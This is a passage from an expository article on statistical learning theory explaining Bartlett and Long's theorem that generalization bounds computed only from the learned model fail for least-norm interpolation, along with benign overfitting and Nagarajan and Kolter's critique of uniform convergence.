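# Bartlett and Long on why generalization bounds fail for interpolating models

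## Generalization bounds and benign overfitting

Peter Bartlett of the University of California, Berkeley, and Philip Long of Google work on statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when a rule learned from examples will predict well on new ones. Their paper *Failures of Model-dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-norm Interpolation*, published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in September 2021, considers generalization bounds computed only from the learned model, the number of training examples and the desired level of confidence. They proved that any such bound, under a mild condition on how it changes with the number of examples, must sometimes be far too pessimistic about a linear model that fits noisy data exactly. On the distributions they constructed, the model's predictions approach the best possible as data accumulate, yet the bound stays above a fixed constant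 for most sample sizes.

### Risk, training error and bounds

Suppose a learning algorithm receives $n$ examples, each consisting of an input $x$ and a numerical label $y$, all independent draws from one unknown distribution. It outputs a predictor $h$. The risk of $h$ is its expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution, which for squared loss means

$$L(h)=\mathbb{E}\big[(y-h(x))^2\big].$$

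No predictor can have a risk below some minimum $L^*$. For squared loss, the function that outputs the average label at each input attains this minimum. If every label equals a true value plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, then $L^*=\sigma^2$, because nobody can predict the noise. The excess risk of $h$ is $L(h)-L^*$. The training error is the average loss on the examples the algorithm has already seen,

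$$\hat L(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i-h(x_i))^2,$$

and the generalization gap is $L(h)-\hat L(h)$. The gap and the excess risk can differ a great deal. With noise variance 1, a predictor with training error 0.3 and risk 1.2 has a gap of 0.9 but an excess risk of only 0.2.

We can compute the training error from the sample, but not the risk, which depends on the unknown distribution. Instead we use a generalization bound, a computable quantity that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, is at least as large as the risk, the excess risk or the gap. The confidence parameter $\delta$ allows for unlucky samples, so a bound with $\delta=0.05$ may fail for at most 5% of samples. A valid bound can still be useless, such as a bound of one million on the excess risk, which holds for most predictors anyone would use.

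### How uniform convergence yields a bound

If someone fixes a predictor before seeing any data, its training error is an average of independent losses, so the law of large numbers puts it close to the risk. This argument doesn't apply to a learned predictor, because the algorithm picked it for doing well on the same sample. If a thousand people each guess ten coin tosses, at least one of them will probably get all ten right, but that person's record is not evidence of skill.

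Uniform convergence is the standard repair. One shows that training error and risk are close for every predictor in a class $\mathcal H$ at once, so that they must be close for whichever one the algorithm selects. The two-sided form limits the absolute difference:

$$\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\big|L(h)-\hat L(h)\big|\le\epsilon .$$

The one-sided form limits only how far the risk can exceed the training error:

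$$\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\big(L(h)-\hat L(h)\big)\le\epsilon .$$

Here $\sup$ is the largest value over the class. The one-sided form is enough to guarantee good predictions, since it rules out a bad predictor that looks good on the sample. The two-sided form also rules out a good predictor that looks bad on the sample, though such a predictor is harmless. In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) observe that existing proofs still essentially control the absolute difference. The 2019 critique by Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter concerns that two-sided form.

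From here a bound on performance relative to the best predictor in the class, $h^*$, takes one line. If $\hat h$ has the smallest training error in $\mathcal H$, then

$$L(\hat h)-L(h^*)=\big[L(\hat h)-\hat L(\hat h)\big]+\big[\hat L(\hat h)-\hat L(h^*)\big]+\big[\hat L(h^*)-L(h^*)\big].$$

Uniform convergence bounds the first bracket, which contains only $\hat h$. The middle bracket cannot be positive because of how $\hat h$ is chosen. The law of large numbers makes the last bracket small because $h^*$ does not depend on the sample.

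How small $\epsilon$ can be depends on how flexible the class is. A common measure of flexibility is Rademacher complexity. To compute it, one assigns a random $+1$ or $-1$ to each training input, finds the function in the class that correlates best with these signs, and averages that correlation over many draws. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) give the classical theorem in their survey *Deep learning*. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected worst difference between risk and training error is at most twice the complexity of the class of losses, and at least half that complexity minus a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. A class that can match random signs therefore has no useful two-sided bound of this sort.

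### Random labels and bounds that adapt

Neural networks can easily match random signs. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, then trained them again after replacing every label with a random one. A version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million weights, far more than the 50,000 training images, reached 100 percent training accuracy both times. With the usual regularizers switched off, its test accuracy was 85.75 percent after training on true labels and 9.78 percent after training on random ones, about what guessing would give.

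The Rademacher complexity of such a class is close to 1, the largest value it can take for outputs of $\pm1$, so the resulting bound is vacuous. Both runs also used the same architecture and training procedure, so a bound that depends only on the class is the same for the network that learned something and the one that learned nothing.

A natural answer was to let the bound depend on the network that training produced. Bartlett and Long point out that Zhang and colleagues' argument concerns a fixed class, containing everything the network could compute or everything training could reach on some data, however unlikely. One can instead sort predictors into nested classes by the size of their weights, prove uniform convergence for each class, and after training use the bound for the smallest class that contains the result. The price for covering all the classes at once is usually modest. For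 one kind of two-layer network, for example, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin give the complexity bound

$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\log (2d)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of input coordinates and $B$ limits the sum of absolute weights into each hidden unit. The number of hidden units does not appear. A huge network with small weights could thus have a good guarantee, while random labels would presumably force the weights up and the guarantee would weaken accordingly. What remained unclear was whether a network that fits noisy labels exactly could ever have weights small enough for this to work.

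### The least-norm interpolant

That question can be analyzed exactly for linear regression. A linear predictor $h(x)=\theta\cdot x$ multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds the results. When there are more weights than examples, many choices of $\theta$ usually fit the training labels perfectly. The least-norm interpolant is the one with the smallest Euclidean norm $\|\theta\|$, the square root of the sum of squared weights.

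Take one training example with input $(2,1)$ and label 5. The weights must satisfy $2\theta_1+\theta_2=5$. The choice $(0,5)$ does, with norm 5, and so does $(2.5,0)$, with norm 2.5. The shortest solution is $(2,1)$, with norm $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. It points in the direction of the input itself, and every other solution adds a perpendicular piece that only makes it longer. For $n$ examples, with the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels in a vector $\mathbf y$, the general formula is

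$$\hat\theta=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}\mathbf y$$

whenever the inverse exists. If no exact fit is possible, as when one input occurs twice with different labels, the definition selects the shortest vector among those with the smallest training error. The choice of norm is less arbitrary than it looks, because gradient descent on squared loss, started from zero weights, converges to this same solution.

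### Why noise makes interpolation puzzling

No one would be surprised if an interpolating predictor did well on noiseless data. Suppose some function of moderate complexity predicts every label perfectly. The simplest function that fits the sample is then no more complex than that function, so a complexity bound applies to it and shrinks as $n$ grows.

This argument fails when there is noise. An interpolant has zero training error, but its risk is at least $\sigma^2$, so its generalization gap is at least $\sigma^2$ however large the sample. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, conclude that no bound on the gap can fall below the noise level. To establish near-optimal prediction, a bound on the gap would have to approach $\sigma^2$ itself. A bound that is loose by a factor of two cannot rule out an excess risk of $\sigma^2$ at any sample size.

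An interpolating model returns the noisy training label at each training input. A fresh label at the same input has independent noise, so the expected squared difference is $2\sigma^2$, twice the best predictor's expected error. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin use this to show that standard weight-norm bounds on excess risk cannot fall below a constant when labels are noisy. Those bounds hold for any distribution of inputs, so they must also hold when the test reuses the training inputs, where the excess risk is at least $\sigma^2$.

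An interpolant can still be accurate if new inputs seldom resemble the training inputs in the ways that let label noise affect predictions. In the small example above, suppose one unit of the label 5 was noise, which adds $(0.4,0.2)$ to the weights. This shifts the prediction by 1 on the old input $(2,1)$, but by $0.4-0.4=0$ on the perpendicular input $(1,-2)$. In very high dimensions, independent inputs can be nearly perpendicular in most of their coordinates.

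### The 2020 theorem

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, a paper with Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler that appeared in its journal version in 2020, worked out when this happens. Benign overfitting means interpolation of noisy labels with excess risk that still goes to zero as the sample grows. For the least-norm interpolant it depends on the covariance spectrum, the list $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ of the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Two "effective ranks" describe what remains of the spectrum after the $k$ largest variances:

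$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

Both ranks count the remaining directions, giving less weight to those with small variance. If the remaining variances are $1,1,1,1$, both ranks equal 4. If they are $1,\,0.1,\,0.1,\,0.1$, then $r_k=1.3$ and $R_k\approx1.64$, because one direction has most of the variance.

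Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k\ge bn$, where $b>1$ is a constant. This splits the spectrum into $k^*$ directions of large variance and a long tail of small ones. The theorem assumes that the inputs have independent components along the principal directions and that neither inputs nor noise have heavy tails. The contribution of the noise to the expected excess risk is then, up to constant factors,

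$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

as long as $k^*$ is a small enough fraction of $n$; otherwise the excess risk stays above a constant multiple of $\sigma^2$. The upper bound has an additional term for the distortion of the true weights, which vanishes if $r_0/n$ does.

The fraction $k^*/n$ is the usual error from estimating $k^*$ weights from $n$ examples. The fraction $n/R_{k^*}$ is the error from fitting the noise, and it is small when the tail contains many more than $n$ directions of similar variance. The interpolant then spreads the noise over all of them, and since fresh inputs vary little along each, the noise barely affects the predictions. Zhou and colleagues describe a simple case with a few informative features and a growing number of "junk" features whose total variance stays fixed. In the limit of infinitely many junk features, the least-norm interpolant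 makes the same predictions as ridge regression on the informative features alone. Ridge regression penalizes large weights and does not interpolate, so the junk features regularize the interpolant without an explicit penalty.

These conditions are demanding in some settings. The excess risk does not vanish when there are as many dimensions as examples and every dimension has the same variance. For a fixed spectrum in infinitely many dimensions of the form $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, Bartlett and colleagues found benign overfitting only when $\alpha=1$ and $\beta>1$. Many more spectra allow it when the dimension is finite but grows faster than the sample size. Whether overfitting is benign also depends on which norm the interpolant minimizes. In *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) recovered the 2020 conditions for the Euclidean norm in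 their setting, but showed that interpolants with the smallest sum of absolute weights can have growing excess risk even on well-behaved inputs.

### A worked spectrum

Bartlett and Long's 2021 construction uses a spectrum with one variance of $1/81$ and $d-1$ variances of $1/d^2$. Suppose there are $n=100$ examples and $d=n^2=10{,}000$ dimensions, the true weights have norm 1, and the noise has variance $1/81\approx0.0123$. Each of the 9,999 small variances is then $10^{-8}$, and they sum to about 0.0001.

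| Quantity | Value at $n=100$ |
|---|---|
| $r_0=1+81(d-1)/d^2$ | 1.008 |
| $r_1=R_1=d-1$ | 9,999 |
| $k^*$ (for any $b$ below 99.99) | 1 |
| $k^*/n$ | 0.0100 |
| $n/R_{k^*}$ | 0.0100 |

The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, but a rough direct calculation gives the size of the effect. Along the small directions, each training input has squared length of about 0.0001, and the inputs are nearly perpendicular. To fit noise of variance $1/81$ in 100 labels, the interpolant needs weights in these directions with a squared norm of about $(100/81)/0.0001\approx12{,}300$, or a norm of about 111. A fresh input has a variance of only $10^{-8}$ in each small direction, so these weights add about 0.00012 to the risk, which is one percent of the noise variance. Error in estimating the single large direction adds about the same amount. The interpolant therefore fits every noisy label, yet its risk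 is within roughly two percent of the smallest possible. With $n=1{,}000$ and $d=n^2$, this gap falls to about 0.2 percent.

The weights do not show this, since their norm is more than a hundred times that of the true weights. For linear predictors of norm at most $B$, the standard upper bound on Rademacher complexity is $\sqrt{B^2\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2/n}$, which is about 1.24 here, while a typical label has magnitude below 0.16. A generalization bound based on this value could not rule out that the interpolant does worse than always predicting zero.

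## The theorem on bounds that see only the learned model

A bound based on the norm of the weights is useless in this example. Bartlett and Long proved in their Theorem 1 that it would not be enough to use other information in the weights, such as how the weights are spread over the coordinates, or even some quantity that nobody has thought of yet.

### Which bounds the theorem covers

Write $h_S$ for the least-norm interpolant of a sample $S$, and $L_P$ and $L_P^*$ for the risk and the smallest possible risk under a distribution $P$. A model-dependent bound is a function $\epsilon(h,n,\delta)$ with positive values. Bartlett and Long require it to be valid for all "unit-scale" distributions, which means that for every such $P$ and every sample size $n$,

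$$\Pr_{S\sim P^n}\big[L_P(h_S)-L_P^*\le\epsilon(h_S,n,\delta)\big]\ge 1-\delta .$$

The function may depend on every weight of the predictor, and the theorem applies whether the function's validity is proved by uniform convergence or by another method. But the function cannot depend on the training sample. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out that it also cannot depend on the training error or the noise level.

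Unit scale is a limit on the tails of the data. If $z=(x,y)$ is an input together with its label, then for every vector $u$,

$$\mathbb{E}\exp\big(u\cdot(z-\mathbb{E}z)\big)\le\exp\big(\|u\|^2/2\big).$$

For Gaussian data this means a variance of at most 1 in every direction. Without some such restriction, no bound could be valid, because a very rare but enormous label would usually be missing from the sample.

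The remaining condition is bounded antimonotonicity. For some constant $B\ge1$, the bound must satisfy

$$\epsilon(h,n_2,\delta)\le B\,\epsilon(h,n_1,\delta)\quad\text{whenever } n_2/2\le n_1\le n_2 .$$

So if the sample size grows by at most a factor of two while the predictor stays the same, the bound worsens by at most a factor of $B$. Most bounds in use improve in that situation. For example, a bound equal to a constant times the norm of the weights, divided by $\sqrt n$, satisfies the condition with $B=1$. The condition does not restrict how the predictor changes as data arrive, and in practice its norm may well grow.

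### Statement of the theorem

For any bound of this kind there is a sequence of unremarkable distributions, one for each sample size, on which the least-norm interpolant is nearly optimal while the bound usually stays above a fixed constant. In symbols, there are positive constants $c_0,\dots,c_4$ and "innocuous" distributions $P_1,P_2,\dots$ such that for every $\delta<c_1$ and all large enough $n$,

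$$\Pr_{S\sim P_n^n}\big[L_{P_n}(h_S)-L_{P_n}^*\le c_0/\sqrt n\,\big]\ge1-\delta ,$$

and yet the set of sample sizes $n$ for which

$$\Pr_{S\sim P_n^n}\big[\epsilon(h_S,n,\delta)>c_2\big]\ge\tfrac12$$

is "strongly $(1-c_3/\ln(1/\delta))$-dense" beyond $c_4\ln(1/\delta)$. (The lemma behind the first inequality has an extra factor of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$, which makes no difference to the rate at any fixed $\delta$.)

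An innocuous distribution has unit scale, Gaussian inputs, and labels that vary continuously for each input. Because the bound fails on such a distribution, its failure is not limited to pathological cases.

The definition of strong density divides the whole numbers into blocks that each run from one perfect square to just before the next. For example, the block that starts at $31^2=961$ ends at 1,023 and contains 63 sample sizes. A set is strongly $\beta$-dense beyond $n_0$ if it contains at least a fraction $\beta$ of every block that starts at $n_0$ or later, so the exceptions, which are the sample sizes outside the set, cannot fill a long run of consecutive sample sizes. The permitted fraction of exceptions, $c_3/\ln(1/\delta)$, shrinks slowly as $\delta$ decreases, since halving it requires squaring $\delta$. This slow rate matters only for the smallest samples that the theorem covers,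 because an intermediate step of the proof limits the fraction to order $\delta+1/n$, which is much smaller when $n$ is large.

### Three distributions

The proof uses three distributions for each $n$. The first, $D_n$, is the benign Gaussian from the worked spectrum, with true weights $\theta^*$ and noise variance $\sigma^2=1/81$. The dimension is now $d=s^4$, where $s$ is $\sqrt n$ rounded down. For $n=1{,}000$ this gives $s=31$ and $d=923{,}521$. Every $n$ in a block has the same $s$, and therefore the same $D_n$.

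The second distribution, $Q_n$, is built from $bn$ inputs drawn from $D_n$. Each draw from $Q_n$ picks one of these inputs uniformly at random and gives it a label with fresh noise, just as $D_n$ would. The paper takes $b=2$, so for $n=1{,}000$ there are 2,000 possible inputs, and a sample of ordinary size will include many of the inputs later used for testing.

The third, $P_n$, has the same Gaussian inputs as $D_n$ but slightly different noise. The reason for this definition is what happens to repeated inputs.

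Suppose one input occurs twice in a sample $S$, with labels 4 and 6. A predictor can output only one value $v$ there, and the squared error $(v-4)^2+(v-6)^2$ is smallest at $v=5$. The least-norm interpolant is therefore the same as if the input had occurred once with label 5. Bartlett and Long merge all repeated inputs in $S$, average their labels, and call the resulting sample the compression of $S$, or $C(S)$. A sample and its compression always produce the same interpolant, so nobody can tell from the weights whether an input was repeated.

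In $P_n$, each label is the average of $Z$ independent labels from $D_n$ for the same input. $Z$ is distributed as the number of times an input occurs in a sample from $Q_n$, given that it occurs at least once. Samples from $P_n$ thus look like samples from $Q_n$ that have been compressed by merging repeated inputs and averaging their labels.

### Why the interpolants are the same

This resemblance is exact only if the number of draws from $Q_n$ is random. With exactly 1,386 draws from 2,000 inputs, the number of times each input occurs would depend on the other counts, because an input that came up often would leave fewer draws for the rest. Poissonization removes this dependence by drawing the total from a Poisson distribution. If that distribution has mean $cn$, the counts are independent Poisson variables, each with mean $c/b$.

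Bartlett and Long set $c=2\ln2\approx1.386$, so the mean count per input is $\ln 2\approx0.693$. The probability that an input never occurs is $e^{-\ln2}=1/2$. About 1,386 draws therefore produce about 1,000 distinct inputs, the original sample size $n$.

Compression keeps each of the 2,000 inputs with probability one half, regardless of where the input lies. The original inputs were independent Gaussian draws, so those that remain are too. Each remaining input's label is the average of $Z$ noisy labels. The compressed sample from $Q_n$ therefore has the same distribution as a sample of $r$ examples from $P_n$, where $r$ is binomial with mean 1,000 and standard deviation of about 22, and so the interpolants of the two samples also have the same distribution.

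The equality holds on average over the random choice of the 2,000 inputs. Someone who knew which inputs had been chosen could easily recognize them in a sample. But a generalization bound must be a function fixed without knowledge of the distribution, so it cannot be tailored to one particular choice of inputs.

### Bad predictions on Q, good predictions on P

At an input that occurs once in the sample, the interpolant returns the noisy training label, so its excess error there is $\sigma^2$ on average. At an input that occurs $k$ times, it averages the $k$ labels, which reduces the average excess error to $\sigma^2/k$. For $n=1{,}000$ the expected numbers are as follows.

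| Occurrences in the sample | Number of inputs | Contribution to excess risk on $Q_n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | about 0.1% of $\sigma^2$ |
| 1 | 693 | 34.7% of $\sigma^2$ |
| 2 | 240 | 6.0% of $\sigma^2$ |
| 3 or more | 67 | 1.1% of $\sigma^2$ |

The proof uses only the second row. A test input from $Q_n$ is one of the 693 inputs that occur once with probability $693/2{,}000$, so the excess risk is at least about 35 percent of the noise variance. The other rows bring it to about 42 percent. These figures hardly vary between samples, because the squared noise averages out over hundreds of inputs. To get a guarantee that holds with overwhelming probability, Bartlett and Long use a weaker lower bound of 173 on the number of inputs that occur once. The excess risk is still at least a fraction of the noise variance that does not shrink as $n$ grows.

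The same interpolant predicts very well on $P_n$. Test inputs are new Gaussian vectors, almost perpendicular to the training inputs in all but one direction. Averaging can only reduce the noise, to about 83 percent of $\sigma^2$ overall. The 2020 theorem on benign overfitting then implies that the excess risk goes to zero at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. The rough calculation for the worked spectrum gives an excess risk of about 0.2 percent of $\sigma^2$ at $n=1{,}000$, less than a hundredth of that on $Q_n$.

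In their 2021 survey, Bartlett and colleagues liken this to their argument about tests that reuse the training inputs. Only about half of the inputs of $Q_n$ occur in the training sample, but $Q_n$ is an ordinary distribution, and training and test examples are both drawn independently from it. Any bound valid for all unit-scale distributions must therefore hold for $Q_n$.

### Where the sample size enters

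If a bound were small for the interpolants learned from $P_n$, it would also be small for those learned from $Q_n$, where the excess risk is large, so it would be invalid. This argument has one gap, because the bound also depends on the sample size. The same predictor comes with a sample size of $n=1{,}386$ if the data are from $Q_n$ but $n=1{,}000$ if they are from $P_n$, so a contrived bound could be large at 1,386 and tiny at 1,000.

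Antimonotonicity excludes this. Since 1,000 lies between half of 1,386 and 1,386, the condition applies, and together with validity on $Q_n$ it gives

$$0.35\,\sigma^2\;\lesssim\;\epsilon(h,1386,\delta)\;\le\;B\,\epsilon(h,1000,\delta).$$

The bound on $P_n$ is at least about $0.35\,\sigma^2/B$. For a bound that never worsens with more data, this minimum is about 0.0043, while the true excess risk is roughly 0.000025. If the bound may worsen tenfold, the minimum falls to 0.00043, which is still a constant. Limiting how much the bound may worsen is therefore a real but weak assumption.

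A bound at this floor would still be informative. If $\theta^*$ points along the direction of large variance, then always predicting zero has excess risk $1/81$, or about 0.0123. A bound of 0.0043 would show that the interpolant avoids about two thirds of that error. Theorem 1 therefore allows informative bounds of this type, but it rules out using them to prove that the excess risk goes to zero. Actual norm-based bounds are much larger than the floor, as the worked spectrum illustrates.

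### From an average to most sample sizes

So far the number of examples from $P_n$ has been a random $r$, but the theorem is about particular sample sizes. Bartlett and Long show that the probability that the bound falls below a small enough constant, averaged over $r$, is at most $3\delta+c_5/n$. One $\delta$ covers samples on which a valid bound may fail. Another covers samples from $Q_n$ in which fewer than half of the draws are distinct, where antimonotonicity would not apply. The third covers unusual samples on which the interpolant does well on $Q_n$. The term $c_5/n$ is the chance that the random choice of inputs gives a $Q_n$ without unit scale, on which the bound need not hold.

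That last possibility also explains the odd variance of $1/81$. The uniform distribution over a finite set of Gaussian draws has slightly irregular tails, so the original Gaussian must be well within the limit. Bartlett and Long show that if the standard deviation is at most $1/9$, the values drawn are very likely to satisfy the tail condition with a scale of $1/3$. They apply this to the coordinate of large variance and to the label. They show separately that the remaining coordinates together satisfy the condition with a scale of $1/3$, so the three scales add up to 1.

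We call a sample size exceptional if the bound is below the threshold with probability greater than one half. By Markov's inequality, the chance that $r$ is exceptional is at most twice the average of this probability over $r$, or $6\delta+2c_5/n$. The binomial distribution of $r$ spreads over a range of order $\sqrt n$, which is also the length of a block, and it gives every sample size in the block a probability of at least a constant over $\sqrt n$, so only a small part of the block can be exceptional. For the block from 961 to 1,023 and $\delta=0.01$, a rough calculation that ignores the $1/n$ term shows that at most 14 percent of the block is exceptional.

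The theorem's probability of one half is therefore a convenient threshold that understates how often the bound is loose. With $\delta=0.01$ and $n$ large, the average chance of a small bound is about 3 percent, so for most sample sizes the bound is loose on nearly every sample.

### Limits and open questions

Bartlett and Long conclude that a bound needs additional information, such as properties of the covariance, to establish benign overfitting. Their two distributions differ in their covariance. Under $P_n$, the small variances extend over almost a million directions. Under $Q_n$, all inputs lie in a space of at most 2,000 dimensions, about twice the number of distinct training inputs, which is far too few to spread out the noise. It is hard to tell from the training inputs which case holds. When overfitting is benign, the variances measured on the sample are almost all within a constant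 factor of one another and are poor estimates of the true ones.

The bound is loose on an innocuous distribution, but the proof also needs it to be valid on $Q_n$, whose inputs are not Gaussian. The theorem therefore doesn't cover bounds that hold only for Gaussian inputs. Most standard bounds don't assume a particular shape for the input distribution, and this generality is usually considered a strength.

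The published theorem covers only the family of spectra described above, for which Bartlett and Long prove that $Q_n$ usually has unit scale. An earlier preprint of their paper stated that the bounds are loose for any sequence of covariance matrices with variances of at most $1/2$.

Bartlett and Long's construction uses a different distribution for each sample size, and they say it is unclear whether this is necessary. The theorem therefore does not describe one fixed learning problem in which the bound stays loose as data accumulate. No fixed distribution in finitely many dimensions could produce such a problem, because once $n$ exceeds $d$ the predictor can no longer fit every noisy label. It would take infinitely many dimensions and one of the few fixed spectra that allow benign overfitting there, and for these the excess risk vanishes only at a rate of about $1/\ln n$. Much of the proof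 seems likely to carry over, since the recipe for the labels of $P_n$ depends on $b$ and $c$ and not on $n$. The proof that $Q_n$ has unit scale would have to change, because it relies on the particular spectrum.

Later work has not clearly settled the question for least-norm regression with noisy labels. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) keeps the same distribution across sample sizes, but its theorems concern classification without noise.

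The other stated limit is that the theorem covers only linear regression. Benign overfitting first attracted attention in deep networks, where the theory is much less developed. The proof does not transfer directly to them because it relies on the least-norm interpolant staying the same when repeated inputs are merged. In a deep network, the number of times an input occurs can change the path of training and therefore the final weights, which might then contain some trace of the repetitions. Bartlett and Long still think it likely that a wider variety of bounds than those they analyzed must sometimes be loose.

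## Nagarajan and Kolter's critique and the bounds that escape

Two years before Bartlett and Long's theorem appeared, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) gave a different argument in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They considered only bounds based on two-sided uniform convergence, but they found a linear problem in which every such bound is nearly useless, even when it is derived with full knowledge of the data distribution and the learning algorithm.

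### A weak signal among junk coordinates

The problem is to classify inputs with labels $y=\pm1$, and there is no label noise. Each input has two parts:

$$x=(2y\,u,\;v),\qquad \|u\|=\frac1{\sqrt n},\qquad v\sim\mathcal N\!\Big(0,\tfrac{32}{D}I\Big).$$

The first part has a few coordinates and determines the label. The second has $D$ random coordinates that are independent of the label. For $n=1{,}000$, the first part has length 0.06 and the second about 5.7.

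A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta\cdot x$. Training starts from zero and takes one gradient step to increase $y\,\theta\cdot x$ on every example, which gives

$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i=\Big(2n\,u,\;\sum_{i=1}^n y_i v_i\Big).$$

The signals all point the same way, so they add up. The junk vectors point in random directions, but each still contributes to the weights. The table shows the classifier's output times the correct label for $n=1{,}000$ and $D=1{,}000{,}000$, so a positive total means a correct prediction.

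| Input | From the signal | From the junk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Fresh example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training example with its junk negated | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The junk contributions have a standard deviation of about 1, so the classifier misclassifies roughly one fresh input in 25,000. On a training input, the weights contain that input's own junk vector, which adds its squared length of 32. Negating the junk changes this to −32, so the classifier gets all 1,000 altered examples wrong.

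The altered dataset $S'$ is exactly as probable as the original sample $S$, because the junk distribution is symmetric. This is fatal for two-sided uniform convergence. Such a bound may ignore a fraction $\delta$ of all samples, but it must ignore the same samples for every predictor. If $\delta\le1/4$, the ignored samples and their negations make up at most half of the total, so there are many pairs $S,S'$ of which the bound can ignore neither. For such a pair, the classifier $h_S$ has risk of at most some small $\epsilon$ and an error of 1 on $S'$, and the bound must be at least

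$$\big|L(h_S)-\hat L_{S'}(h_S)\big|\ge1-\epsilon .$$

Nagarajan and Kolter prove this in their Theorem 3.1 for any $\epsilon>0$, provided that $D$ exceeds $n$ by a large enough logarithmic factor. They use the smallest possible class, which contains only the classifiers that the algorithm learns from samples to which the bound applies. The bound would still be at least $1-\epsilon$ even if all of these classifiers had a risk below $\epsilon$. Replacing the norm of the weights with a better measure therefore doesn't help. The norm here is about $6\sqrt n$, which cancels the $1/\sqrt n$ in standard bounds.

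### Good models that look bad

The argument depends on the absolute value of the gap between training and test error. Nagarajan and Kolter remark that their result would not apply to one-sided bounds, but they consider these hypothetical, since existing techniques bound the gap in both directions.

They make the same claim about PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern a random predictor drawn from a distribution around the learned one. These bounds usually appear in one-sided form, but the underlying inequality limits how far training error and risk can differ in either direction. A guarantee for a single predictor requires removing the randomness, and Nagarajan and Kolter analyze the two main ways of doing so. One adds terms for how much the random changes to the weights affect the loss, and in their example the resulting bound is at least $e^{-3/2}-\epsilon$, or about 0.22. An error bound of 0.22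 would beat guessing, but it can't explain an error near zero. The other keeps the random changes too small to overturn predictions made with a wide margin, and gives a bound of at least about $1-3.5\epsilon$. They suspect that no purely one-sided way of removing the randomness exists, but do not prove it.

Bartlett and Long object that this failure doesn't bear on guarantees of accuracy. Such a guarantee needs only that bad models rarely perform well on the training data. The example shows a good model performing badly on some sample, which would matter for proving that a model is inaccurate.

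Zhou and colleagues add that the approach cannot be extended to one-sided bounds. If every classifier in the class has risk below $\epsilon$, each classifier's risk exceeds its training error by less than $\epsilon$ on any sample, so one-sided uniform convergence holds automatically. This argument is circular, however, because one must know the risks to choose the class.

The circularity disappears if the bound's designer does not know the exact distribution. In *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022) required a bound to work for a family of problems like Nagarajan and Kolter's, in which the signal can point in any direction. They proved that one-sided uniform convergence also fails under this requirement.

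We can use the numbers in the table to see how this can happen. If the designer does not know whether the signal is $u$ or $-u$, the class must contain the classifiers learned in both cases. Negating the signal part of every input in a sample with signal $u$ produces a typical sample for the signal $-u$, and the classifier learned from that sample usually belongs to the class. On the original sample, this classifier's signal part contributes −4 and its junk part 32, so it classifies every example correctly. On fresh inputs only the −4 remains, so it is almost always wrong.

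The objection is therefore correct about the 2019 theorem, but one-sided bounds avoid the problem only if they can rely on strong assumptions about the distribution. Glasgow and colleagues also prove accuracy in their setting by other means. A classifier's margin is the smallest value of its output times the label on the training data, with the weights scaled to length 1. If the signal is strong enough, every classifier with a margin close to the largest possible is accurate, while one with half that margin may fail completely.

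| | Nagarajan and Kolter | Glasgow and colleagues | Bartlett and Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Linear classification without label noise | The same, with unknown signal direction | Linear regression with label noise |
| Distributions for which the bound must hold | One, known in advance | A family of similar distributions | All with unit scale |
| Bounds ruled out | Two-sided uniform convergence | One-sided uniform convergence | Any bounded antimonotonic bound on excess risk computed from the predictor, $n$ and $\delta$ |
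| Bounds not ruled out | One-sided bounds | Guarantees specific to near-largest margins | Bounds that also use the training data or the covariance |

### Bounding a surrogate

The junk-negation argument also works for least-norm regression with noisy labels, and Zhou and colleagues apply it to their problem with junk features. If there are no informative features, the labels are pure noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and an interpolant trained on the negated inputs $-x_i$ with labels $y_i$ predicts $-y_i$ at the original input $x_i$. Its errors on the original sample are $2y_i$, with an average square of $4\sigma^2$, while its risk is close to $\sigma^2$. Any two-sided bound must therefore be at least $3\sigma^2$. The true generalization gap is only $\sigma^2$, so the bound is too large by at least $2\sigma^2$ however many examples there are. The result covers many other interpolation methods.

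Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, proved a similar failure with a lower limit of $1.5\sigma^2$, but they proposed a way around it. They apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a different predictor that is easier to analyze, and then account separately for the difference. For regression, the surrogate $\hat h_0$ is the least-norm interpolant of the same inputs with the noise removed from their labels. The gap of the actual interpolant $\hat h$ splits into three parts:

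$$L(\hat h)-\hat L(\hat h)=\big[L(\hat h)-L(\hat h_0)\big]+\big[L(\hat h_0)-\hat L(\hat h_0)\big]+\big[\hat L(\hat h_0)-\hat L(\hat h)\big].$$

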